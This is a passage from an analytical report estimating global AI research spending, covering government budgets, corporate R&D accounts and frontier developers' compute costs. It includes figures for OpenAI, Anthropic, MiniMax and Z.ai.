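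The narrow rule is the best of the three for measuring core AI research. It misses some new methods that come out of applied projects, but counting every hospital study that trains a neural network would be a much larger error.

### China

China's budget reports don't list AI separately. Acharya and Arnold, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the best-known estimate by working down from the national total.

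One estimate of China's public spending on civilian AI research starts with the 437 billion yuan that the finance ministry reported for all civilian research in 2018. For basic research, it uses AI's share of grant money from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of such work, which was 1–3%. For applied research and development, it uses AI's share of the National Key R&D Programs, rounded to 3–10%. Applying these shares to all civilian research gives $1.7–5.7 billion.

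Their defence estimate is much rougher. The ministry's total for science and technology included 309 billion yuan of unexplained spending. Acharya and Arnold assumed that some or all of this was military, that about 60% of the military part was for research, and that 1–10% of that research was on AI. This added $0.3–2.7 billion, for a total of $2.0–8.4 billion. They used the market exchange rate; at recent purchasing-power rates, the figures would roughly double.

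Colvin and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses thought no credible national total was possible, because the two programmes with good data made up only about 10% of the government's civilian research, and both they and CSET had chosen programmes already known to fund AI. Colvin's team found $138 million of AI research in the programmes they examined, compared with CSET's figures of $211–452 million.

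Their objection is good, and the CSET range is too uncertain to use to calculate a share. Still, the range makes it unlikely that China's government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research in 2018, as some commentators believed. Many of the larger numbers came from government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the funds' committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan and says that nearly a quarter of their money went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. But buying a stake in a company isn't research spending, and the company may use only a fraction of the money for research.

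Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate for all of China. The National Natural Science Foundation's grant budget for 2026 is 41.86 billion yuan, or about $6.15 billion (CGTN, 2026). At CSET's 1–3% share, AI would get $60–185 million. AI's share has almost certainly risen since 2018, but even 15%, the top of Fundstat's range for Western funders, would be about $0.9 billion.

### The European Union

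European figures vary even more widely than Chinese ones, mainly because they measure different things. In 2018 the European Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from the EU budget. ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* reports that the Commission hopes to double annual AI spending in Horizon Europe, its main research programme, to €3 billion, which implies about €1.5 billion now.

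Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* cites an OECD estimate that total AI investment in the EU was about €257 billion in 2023, or €224 billion without research and development. The difference implies about €33 billion of AI research and development, but that includes spending by companies as well as governments.

The Commission's figures also leave out spending by national governments. Fundstat found AI grants from French, Spanish and Dutch funders on top of the EU's, and it didn't cover Germany. Announced targets are even harder to interpret, because they can combine public money, hoped-for private money, research and data centres. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) examines whether anyone can verify the EU's claims, including a €200 billion investment target from February 2025. The most useful figure for research funded from the EU budget is €1.5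 billion a year, though it comes from a press announcement and probably includes a good deal of research that merely uses AI.

### Public money beside company money

In 2023 US federal agencies reported $3.2 billion of AI research to NITRD, and American companies reported about 20 times as much, $64.8 billion, in the business survey. The two counts use different definitions, and the company figure includes some work the government paid for, but these problems are too small to explain the gap. Even if the true company figure were only half as large, companies would still have spent about ten times as much as the government.

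A count of public money alone would miss about 95% of American AI research, compared with about three-quarters of research in general. Businesses accounted for 73% of research spending across the OECD in 2024, according to the OECD. The federal government still pays for 40% of American basic research, down from 58% in 2000.

Counting only public grants would misrepresent AI research. Public grants mostly pay for university work on methods and for uses of AI in medicine and other sciences, while companies pay for nearly all the training of large commercial models. Growth in public grants is therefore a poor guide to growth in the whole field.

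The US federal total for AI research in 2024, $3.9 billion, is about 0.1% of the world's $3.8 trillion of research spending. If all governments together spent five times the US amount, public AI research would be about 0.5% of the world total.

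## Reading company accounts

Companies pay for most AI research, and those listed on a stock exchange have to publish accounts. Many of these accounts have a line for research and development, called research expense here, which gives outsiders a figure to work from.

The accounts are also published quickly and are fairly reliable. Companies listed in the United States report every three months, and auditors check the annual figures. At the end of 2026 the latest official figure for American AI research was for 2023, while accounts already covered most of 2026. Accounts record money already spent, so they are more reliable than forecasts. In the 2023 US business survey, companies expected to do $815 billion of research in the United States in 2024. SSTI's total for that year is $765 billion, so the forecast was 6–7% too high.

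The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research, which account for over 90% of the research that businesses fund worldwide. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Apple have doubled their share of this group's spending in a decade, to around 15%, according to Science|Business. These five companies also do a large part of the world's AI research, so their annual reports cover much of it.

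The trouble is that research expense includes all of a company's research, whatever the subject, and follows rules meant for investors.

### What research expense includes

A company's accounts show how much its research reduced the year's profit. This often differs from how much research the company did that year, which is what statisticians want to know.

Under US accounting rules, a company deducts nearly all research and development costs from profit immediately. These costs include pay, materials, contractors, some overheads and depreciation, the yearly loss in value of the company's equipment. The main exception is software, where a company can record some late development costs as an asset. Most large companies outside the United States and China follow international rules, which treat research the same way. But under these rules, once a project is technically feasible and likely to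 make money, and meets a few other conditions, the company must record further development costs as an asset and spread them over later years. Two companies with identical projects can therefore report different research expenses if they follow different rules.

Both sets of rules depart from the *Frascati Manual* in ways that matter for AI:

- Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life, while the manual counts the full price in the year of purchase. If a developer buys $10 billion of chips for research and expects them to last five years, its research expense rises by $2 billion in the first year. Under the manual, its research spending rises by $10 billion. If it rents the chips instead, the rent counts in full as it falls due under either system.
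- When a company buys another's unfinished research, US rules sometimes make it charge the whole price as research expense. The manual leaves this out, because the seller did the work.
- A company that does research for a paying customer usually records the cost under sales. Official statistics count it as research by the company that did the work.
- Accounts cover a whole corporate group, wherever its laboratories are, while official statistics cover one country at a time.

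Companies also have some freedom in what they report as research and development. A software company may include the entire cost of its engineering department, even staff whose routine work would fail the manual's five tests.

### From accounts to the official total

In the US business survey, companies start from the research expense in their accounts and then adjust it, so the survey shows how much these differences matter. The figures below are from NCSES for 2023, in billions of dollars.

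| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worldwide research expense | 897.5 |
| Remove costs that don't fit the survey's definition | −65.8 |
| Worldwide research paid for by the company | 831.7 |
| Remove research done abroad | −150.9 |
| Research in the United States paid for by the company | 680.8 |
| Remove research done by others | −45.3 |
| Add research done with others' money | +86.3 |
| Official total for business research | 721.8 |

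The first adjustment removes spending that doesn't count as research, which is just 7% of the expense. The others assign spending to a country or company. Research done abroad, for example, is left out of the US total but still belongs in the world total.

On average, research expense is a decent guide to research spending. The adjustment may differ greatly between industries, but NCSES doesn't publish it for each one. Drug companies often buy unfinished research, and those purchases could account for a good part of the $65.8 billion. Software companies might have little to remove, or a lot if they report routine engineering as research. Even a 20% error would be small compared with the uncertainty about how much of their research is on AI.

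### What the money buys

NCSES also breaks down the $680.8 billion of research that companies paid for in the United States in 2023:

| Cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 338.9 | 50% |
| Stock awards to staff | 83.3 | 12% |
| Temporary staff and on-site contractors | 27.9 | 4% |
| Contract and collaborative research | 45.3 | 7% |
| Materials and supplies | 36.9 | 5% |
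| Depreciation and amortisation | 24.1 | 4% |
| Other purchased services | 20.4 | 3% |
| Equipment charged to profit at once | 11.1 | 2% |
| Leased buildings and equipment | 11.0 | 2% |
| Royalties and licences | 4.0 | 1% |
| All other costs | 77.9 | 11% |

About two-thirds of research spending goes on people, so research expense can rise simply because researchers' pay has risen. This is a real concern in AI, where a few companies compete for the same people. Research expense can also keep rising after a boom in share prices, even if prices have since fallen, because a company normally values a stock award on the day it grants it and spreads the cost over the years the employee has to stay.

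Rented computing has no line of its own, which is the most important omission for AI. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider could put the bill under leased equipment, other purchased services or all other costs. Those three categories came to $109 billion, or 16% of the total, and rented computing could have been a small part of that or most of it. Spending on computing that companies own is just as hard to find, because depreciation also covers laboratories, office buildings and test equipment.

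Companies reported another $38.0 billion of capital spending for research, which NCSES lists separately and leaves out of the official total. Replacing depreciation with this spending, as the *Frascati Manual* recommends, would raise the $680.8 billion by only 2%. The difference is probably much larger for AI developers, because they buy so many chips. But companies assigned only 4% of their domestic capital spending to research in 2023, so counting all data-centre spending as research would go far beyond what they reported.

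### Where research is growing

The OECD's tracker of 60 large companies is the best source for recent growth. These companies account for close to 46% of the research spending by companies on the European Commission's list. The OECD adjusts the research figures in their accounts by removing research bought through takeovers, adding back development costs that companies recorded as assets, and linking figures across company splits and reporting changes.

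Research spending by the 60 companies was 13.9% higher after inflation in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Gibson (2026), *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*. Growth was 5.6% for 2025 as a whole. In the first half of 2026, spending rose 23% in software and computer services and 20% in computer hardware and electronics, but only 2% in life sciences. Car and aerospace companies cut their research spending for the fourth half-year in a row.

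Software made up about 35% of the tracker's spending in 2025 and hardware at least another 25%. Weighted by those shares, the two sectors accounted for more than nine-tenths of the growth in early 2026. Higher wages across the economy or looser accounting would probably have raised drug companies' figures too, so the cause seems specific to the computing industry, and AI is the obvious candidate. Gibson reports that spending grew fastest at Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics, and that their own reports imply the growth is linked to developing and deploying advanced AI models.

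This is good evidence that AI research is growing, but it doesn't show by how much. Some of the extra money paid for other chips, phones and software. The tracker also covers only the largest companies, although Gibson says several fast-growing ones in the same business are approaching the size needed for inclusion.

Xinhua reports a WIPO estimate that corporate research spending grew 5.8% in 2025 to a record $1.5 trillion, driven by software, AI and defence. Government research budgets in OECD countries fell 2.7% after inflation that year, so companies' share of all research spending has probably risen further.

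The EU scoreboard is slower but much broader. Its latest edition, published in December 2025, covers the financial year 2024. The 2,000 companies it covers spent €1,446 billion on research, up 6.3% on the year before. Software accounted for 24.9% of this, up from 13% in 2015. Computer hardware accounted for 22.0%, health for 19.9% and cars for 13.6%.

The scoreboard assigns all of a company's research spending to the sector of its main business and the country of its headquarters. Amazon is classed as a software company, so its research on warehouse robots counts as software research, and a carmaker's work on self-driving counts as automotive research. *Tracking R&D Leadership* (Long, 2026) uses the same data to estimate that American software companies spent $302 billion on research in 2024, 80% of the sector's total, and that Chinese software companies spent $36 billion.

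That comparison uses market exchange rates, which makes Chinese research look smaller than it is. Long estimates that the money that supports one research worker in the United States supports 2.3 in China. Adjusting for this raises China's share of research in nine advanced industries from 13% to 25%. For the same reason, dividing a figure from company accounts by the world total in purchasing-power dollars understates China's part in AI.

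### Five large technology companies

None of the five companies below gives a figure for AI research. Accounting rules don't require companies to break down their research spending by subject, and doing so would show competitors where the money is going. The 2023 figures for the first three companies are the most useful for comparison, because the latest official survey with an AI figure covers the same year.

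Alphabet's research expense was $45.4 billion in 2023, according to a table by R&D World. Most spending of this kind goes to engineers' pay and equipment. Alphabet's figure covers Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, but also search, the Android operating system, cloud software and self-driving cars. Even an engineer at Google might struggle to say how much of it goes to AI, because the company has used machine learning in search and advertising for years.

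Meta spent $38.5 billion on research in 2023, and the OECD estimates that this spending grew by over 30% in 2025. Meta's reported research expense combines work on AI models with work on virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and the software behind Facebook and Instagram. A few years ago, counting all research expense as AI would have been more misleading for Meta than for any other company, because it was spending so heavily on virtual reality. If Meta has since moved staff from headsets to AI, its spending on AI research has grown faster than its total research expense.

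Microsoft reported $27.2 billion in research expense for its 2023 financial year, which ended in June. That is surprisingly low for a company so prominent in AI. One reason is that much of the research behind its AI products took place at OpenAI. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, but money invested in another company doesn't appear as research expense. The OECD's tracker missed the first wave of AI research for the same reason.

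Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, increased its research spending by 43% in 2025, the fastest growth of the 60 companies in the OECD's tracker. Its research covers chips, networking equipment, graphics, software and some AI models of its own. Nearly all of it now helps people build or run AI, but much of it is hardware engineering, which would not be counted as core AI research.

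Amazon is the hardest case because it reports no research expense. Its nearest line, "technology and infrastructure", came to $85.6 billion in 2023. OpenCapital's *Technology & Infrastructure* puts it at $29.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025, up 25% in a year. This line covers research staff, but also the running costs of data centres. According to its *Segment Information*, Amazon assigns most of the infrastructure costs to AWS, its cloud business, based on use. Much of that infrastructure serves paying customers, so counting the whole line as research would seriously overstate Amazon's research spending.

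When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about its research spending, Amazon (2025) replied only that it spends "tens of billions of dollars each year", so outsiders have to estimate a more exact figure. The OECD works backwards from the tax credits that Amazon receives for research in the United States. One common version of the credit is worth 14% of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. A company with steady spending would get back 7% of it, so a credit of $3.5 billion would imply spending of $50 billion. A real estimate also has to allow for growth in spending, research abroad and costs that don't qualify for the credit.

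The choice greatly affects the totals. The Commission used to leave Amazon out of its scoreboard (Buntz, 2025, *How much does Amazon invest in R&D?*). Alphabet came first in the 2024 edition, with €39.8 billion. A year later Amazon came first, with €65.3 billion (Topyıldız, *2025 AB Endüstriyel AR-GE Yatırım Puan Tablosu*). That is about $68 billion, a fifth less than Amazon's technology and infrastructure line for the year before. Anyone who compares the totals of the two editions could mistake Amazon's inclusion for €65 billion of new research spending.

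### Deciding how much of it is AI

The simplest method is to count all of a technology company's research spending as AI, but this includes work that uses AI without being AI research, such as a payroll program written with AI tools. The method is easier to justify than it used to be, because AI is now part of most of these companies' products and their engineers use it to write software.

This method greatly overestimates AI research spending. In 2023, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $111 billion in research expenses, while the US business survey found $64.8 billion of AI research at all American companies. Some of the $111 billion paid for research abroad, which the survey's AI figure excludes. Companies in the survey did 82% of their self-funded research in the United States. Applying that share to the three companies reduces their total to $91 billion, which is still well above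 the survey's figure for all companies.

Another method is to take the AI share of research spending from the survey and apply it to the spending in company accounts. The St. Louis Fed found that information companies classified about 20% of their research spending as AI in 2023. For Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, that share gives $22 billion, a fifth of the simplest method's estimate. The share is probably too low for these three because the average includes many software publishers and telecoms companies that do little AI research. It is also out of date for 2026 and has the survey's problems with missing answers and relabelling.

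Job adverts are a more current source. An analyst can work out what share of a company's engineering vacancies require AI skills, then apply that share to its research expense. But adverts cover only the people a company wants to hire, and most of its staff are already there. If a company has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 work on AI, and hires another 1,000, of whom 600 will work on AI, this method would put AI at 60% of its research, though under 15% of its researchers would work on AI after the hiring. The method can also underestimate AI's share, because a company can move existing engineers to AI without advertising. Adverts also don't show spending on computing.

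Patents are a worse guide to how much of a company's research spending goes to AI, though they may help to rank companies by their interest in it. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so patent data lack the timeliness that is the main advantage of accounts. Counting patents also gives a small improvement the same weight as a major new method, and AI developers often keep their best methods secret.

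Business segments, the divisions for which a company reports separate results, don't isolate AI spending at any of these five companies, because the companies define them by product and customer. Amazon's segments are North America, International and AWS, and its AI work runs across all three. Segment figures are in money and come from the company itself, so they would work well for a company whose AI business was a separate segment.

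The survey's industry share is the best of these methods for a lower figure, because it comes from people who know what the projects are. The full research expense is a reasonable upper limit. It is about five times the lower figure, and job adverts or patents can't narrow that gap much.

### How high the limit is

Long's figures for the United States, China and the rest of the world add up to an upper limit of about $375 billion for the software industry in 2024. If the whole sector has grown as fast as the software companies in the OECD's tracker, the limit will be roughly $530 billion in 2026, at 2024 prices. That is probably a little high, since the largest companies have been growing faster than the rest. Including computer hardware would nearly double the limit, but most of the extra research would be on phones, memory chips and other products that have little to do with AI methods.

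The limit doesn't cover developers that published no accounts in 2024, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also be too low, because company accounts spread the cost of chips over several years. Research expense is therefore most likely to understate spending on AI research at the companies expanding their computing fastest.

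## Counting the computing power AI developers use for research

The companies that build the most advanced AI models spend more on computing for research than on the people who do it. In most other research, people are the larger cost, and they accounted for about two-thirds of spending in the 2023 US business survey. A measure based on salaries would therefore miss the largest cost of frontier AI research. The alternative is to count the computing power used for research directly.

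Most of the arguments for this approach come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It argues that computing power is a major cause of AI progress as well as an expense. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) claims that "compute scaling", the use of ever larger amounts of computing power, "has driven much of the progress in AI so far". Spending on research compute also includes less unrelated work than research expense does. A dollar of Alphabet's research expense may have gone on Android, whereas almost any definition of AI research would cover what Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spends on research compute.

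Official surveys already count rented computing, so a survey that every company answered properly would include it. The bigger problem is that the figures come out late. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is 0.7% of the $64.8 billion of AI research in the US survey for that year, so leaving it out would have changed the total very little. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, and the official figures for that year probably won't appear before 2028.

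### How outsiders estimate research compute

The best evidence comes from developers that sell shares to the public, because they must first publish detailed accounts. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both gave figures for research compute. Anthropic's prospectus became public in October 2026.

For companies that haven't published accounts, analysts piece together press reports. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures in The Information, a technology news site:

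1. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Its expenses were therefore about $9.7 billion.
2. It spent $4.1 billion on training models. Epoch counts all of this as research compute.
3. Its gross margin was 40%, so the direct costs of its sales came to 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch counts all of this as serving.
4. The remaining $2.9 billion went on staff and everything else.

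The second and third steps are the weakest. "Training" in a news report might or might not include small experiments, and direct costs can include customer support and payment fees as well as computing. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

A developer's computing purchases can also be traced through its suppliers' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, did this for Anthropic before the company's own prospectus was public. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either side can cancel at 90 days' notice. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter of 2026, this contract made up 38% of its computing bill for the quarter. But Anthropic's larger contracts with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger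 totals. A supplier's accounts also can't show whether the customer used the chips for research or for serving users.

Analysts can also estimate a company's computing power from the electricity capacity of its data centres. OpenAI has given annual figures for the capacity it uses, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert them into chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the capacity added each year has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales, and divides the added power among them. For example, if each chip and its share of the cooling and networking drew 1.5 kilowatts, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 would run nearly 1.3 million chips. Multiplying the number of chips by a rental price gives a cost. Chip counts are a useful check on financial accounts, but analysts still have to guess how much of the chips' time went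 on research.

### What AI developers spend their money on

Epoch's breakdown covers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Serving | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
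| Staff | 2,900, including other costs (30%) | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Research compute is the largest cost at all three. MiniMax spent three times as much on it as on its entire staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. Since the staff figures include people who sell products or run the office, the gap between research compute and researchers' pay is even wider.

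The share of computing that goes to research rather than serving customers varies a lot between developers, and seems to depend on how many customers a company has. Research took 95% of Z.ai's computing budget, 79% of MiniMax's and 60% of Anthropic's, so one developer's ratio can't safely be applied to another.

OpenAI isn't in this table, but its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026. The technology writer Ed Zitron published them, and the Financial Times confirmed them. The figures in the table below are in billions of dollars and come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026).

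| | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research expense | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| All expenses | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | – |

OpenAI's research expense was nearly two and a half times as high in 2025 as in 2024. This figure is a much better guide to AI research spending than Alphabet's or Meta's, because nearly all of OpenAI's research is on AI.

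OpenAI's accounts don't list computing separately, but its payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a good substitute. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion of these payments recorded as research expense was most likely for training models. If all of it was for computing, then computing made up at least 55% of OpenAI's research expense. The other $8.6 billion went to researchers' salaries and stock awards, and to anything else OpenAI counts as research, including any computing from other suppliers.

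Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that can be used to check the total. He said OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, almost exactly what OpenAI paid Microsoft. The match may be partly a coincidence, because OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, and its payments to Microsoft may include a share of its revenue under their partnership.

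If the payments under research expense were for research compute and those under cost of revenue were for serving models, research accounted for 64% of the combined payments. That is close to Epoch's figure of 60% for Anthropic in the same year. If part of the $6.05 billion was a share of revenue rather than payment for computing, research's share of computing was higher.

### Most research compute doesn't go on the final training run

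People most often quote the cost of an AI model's final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates training data with other models and trains some models that it never releases. In the Epoch newsletter article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare the cost of final runs with the cost of all research compute at three developers.

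| Developer | Period | Research compute | Final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The research compute for MiniMax and Z.ai comes from their listing documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, because neither company disclosed it. They started from the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model and used this formula:

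Cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's top speed is given in operations per second, and multiplying it by 3,600 gives operations per hour. Utilisation is the share of that top speed the chip achieves. It is far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, the training run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15–35% plausible for most training, and prices of $1.50–3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. To allow for this, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also compared each period's spending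 with models released about three months later, since developers pay for research before they release its results.

The MiniMax figure is the least reliable. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the company's total still includes research on them. The total is also in doubt. Epoch's spending breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year that includes those nine months. These figures are inconsistent unless they use different definitions of research compute. If the quarter missing from Epoch's breakdown cost half as much as an average quarter of 2025, the share would be about 19%.

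For Z.ai, the total includes only fees paid to outside computing suppliers. Adding the cost of its own equipment would lower the share taken by final runs. Utilisation is uncertain for all the Chinese models, especially in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. The article gives a range of 5–20% for this stage in one place and 1–10% in another. Lower utilisation means a higher cost.

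The main finding holds despite these problems. Even if Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million and the other estimates stayed the same, final runs would still make up less than half of MiniMax's research compute.

Published training costs greatly understate research spending, even when they are accurate. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs, about $5 billion on research compute and $7.8 billion on research overall. Its research spending was about 16 times the cost of the final runs. The gap would be larger for a single model's training cost, because the $480 million covers all the models that came out of that year's research.

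The finding also makes it less important whether a final run counts as research under the *Frascati Manual*. The earlier experiments are much easier to classify, and excluding every final run would remove only 10–23% of the research compute at these three companies.

A standard multiplier would let anyone who knew the cost of a training run estimate the research behind it. At these companies it would be between about 4 and 10. It should be lower for companies that follow others, because they can copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

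The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because they involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Cost is the right unit for measuring research spending, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one.

### Checking the estimates against Anthropic's prospectus

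Anthropic's draft prospectus allows a rare check of an outside estimate against a company's own figures. Epoch estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The prospectus reportedly put computing and infrastructure at $7.3 billion that year, so Epoch's estimate was about 7% below that. Josh You's figures of $433 million in 2023 and fourfold annual growth give a similar total of $6.9 billion for 2025.

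That is a good result for an estimate made from press reports. But it tests only the sum of spending on research compute and serving, while AI's share of research spending depends on how that sum is split. If Anthropic had spent $5.1 billion on research compute and $1.7 billion on serving, the sum would be the same and Epoch's research figure would be a fifth too low.

For the first half of 2026, the prospectus does separate research computing from computing that serves customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the computing went to research, and that Anthropic estimates less than a third served customers. Serving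 customers therefore cost less than $3 billion. If the rest went to research, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research computing in half a year, compared with Epoch's figure of $4.1 billion for all of 2025.

This split is hard to reconcile with Epoch's for 2025. Epoch's figures imply that serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue that year, but it cost at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have become much cheaper to run or raised its effective prices, and either is plausible for a company growing this fast. But some of the fall could come from a difference in what counts as serving. A developer has to decide, for example, how to classify the computing for people who use its models for free. Research's share of Anthropic's computing may therefore have risen less than the move from 60% to over two-thirds suggests.

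Anthropic's research expense should be considerably larger than its spending on research compute, because the expense also includes pay. All these figures could still change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, is a preliminary prospectus and states that it is "not complete and may be changed".

Spending has since grown faster still. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体. By You's estimates, Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

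Some of the latest growth reflects higher prices. The third-quarter figure includes $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic much more than the same computing would have under multi-year contracts. If it cost 50% more, for instance, Anthropic would have paid about $8.2 billion for the quarter at long-term prices.

### How Anthropic divides its research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published more detail on its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic gave its own figures for each.

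From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Adding the two figures together may count some computing twice, because an AI agent can do safety research.

The 6% is safety work's share of research compute, which excludes serving models to users. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's computing that week, safety work used about 4% of the total. The figure also covers only one week, a short period for a company whose computing needs jump whenever it starts a large training run. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, includes Anthropic's warning that the figure should not be treated as a measure of its overall safety effort, because safety research usually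 needs less computing than training frontier models.

The 12% matters because when an AI agent runs an experiment that a person would otherwise have run, part of the cost of research moves from salaries to computing. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used Claude to produce this figure, which is a separate measure from the 12%. If the trend continues, research compute will increasingly include work that used to appear under salaries. Spending on it could then grow faster than research spending as a whole, and a measure that left out computing would miss more of the total each year.

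### How much of the world's AI computing the frontier developers use

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The five developers Epoch tracks (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) together probably used less than half. The rest goes to uses such as running recommendation systems, serving other companies' models and supporting research elsewhere.

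These estimates are much more reliable for some developers than for others. Epoch AI regards OpenAI as the clearest case. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are harder to estimate because they use only some of their parent companies' huge numbers of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their computing costs are mostly rent. Adding that rent to what the owners paid for the same chips counts the chips twice.

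Epoch's shares allow a rough upper estimate of what frontier developers spent on research compute in 2025. If $17 billion bought OpenAI 10–15% of the world's AI computing, all of it would have cost about $115–170 billion at the same prices. If the five developers used at most half of that, worth $57–86 billion, and 60% of their computing was for research, they spent at most $35–50 billion on research compute. The estimate is rough because it compares a full year's spending with a share measured at the end of the year, and because it assumes that Google and Meta divide their computing between research and serving users as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

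Known spending gives a lower and more reliable figure. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft and Epoch's estimate for Anthropic add up to $14.7 billion in 2025. For 2026, Brockman put OpenAI's computing bill at $50 billion. At the company's 64% research share, about $32 billion of that would go to research. If Anthropic's fourth quarter costs as much as its third, its computing will cost nearly $29 billion for the year, and two-thirds of that, or about $19 billion, would go to research. Together the two companies would spend about $51 billion on research computing in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. This estimate relies on a forecast and on research shares from earlier periods, so it could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

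Even accurate figures for all five developers would leave out most of the organisations that do AI research, including banks, carmakers, and university groups and start-ups that rent a few hundred chips. Counting only computing also leaves out staff pay, which is a larger share of the cost for organisations that don't train huge models. These omissions are significant. In 2022, American semiconductor companies alone reported $5.1 billion of AI research, $1 billion more than Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025.

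## Counting all investment in AI, including chips and data centres

The broadest tallies of AI spending combine research with chips, data centres, software, training courses and sometimes the price of whole companies. Their totals are much larger than those from other methods, and most of the money isn't spent on research. The equipment that researchers do use is difficult to count because official rules treat it in different ways.

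### The case for a broad count

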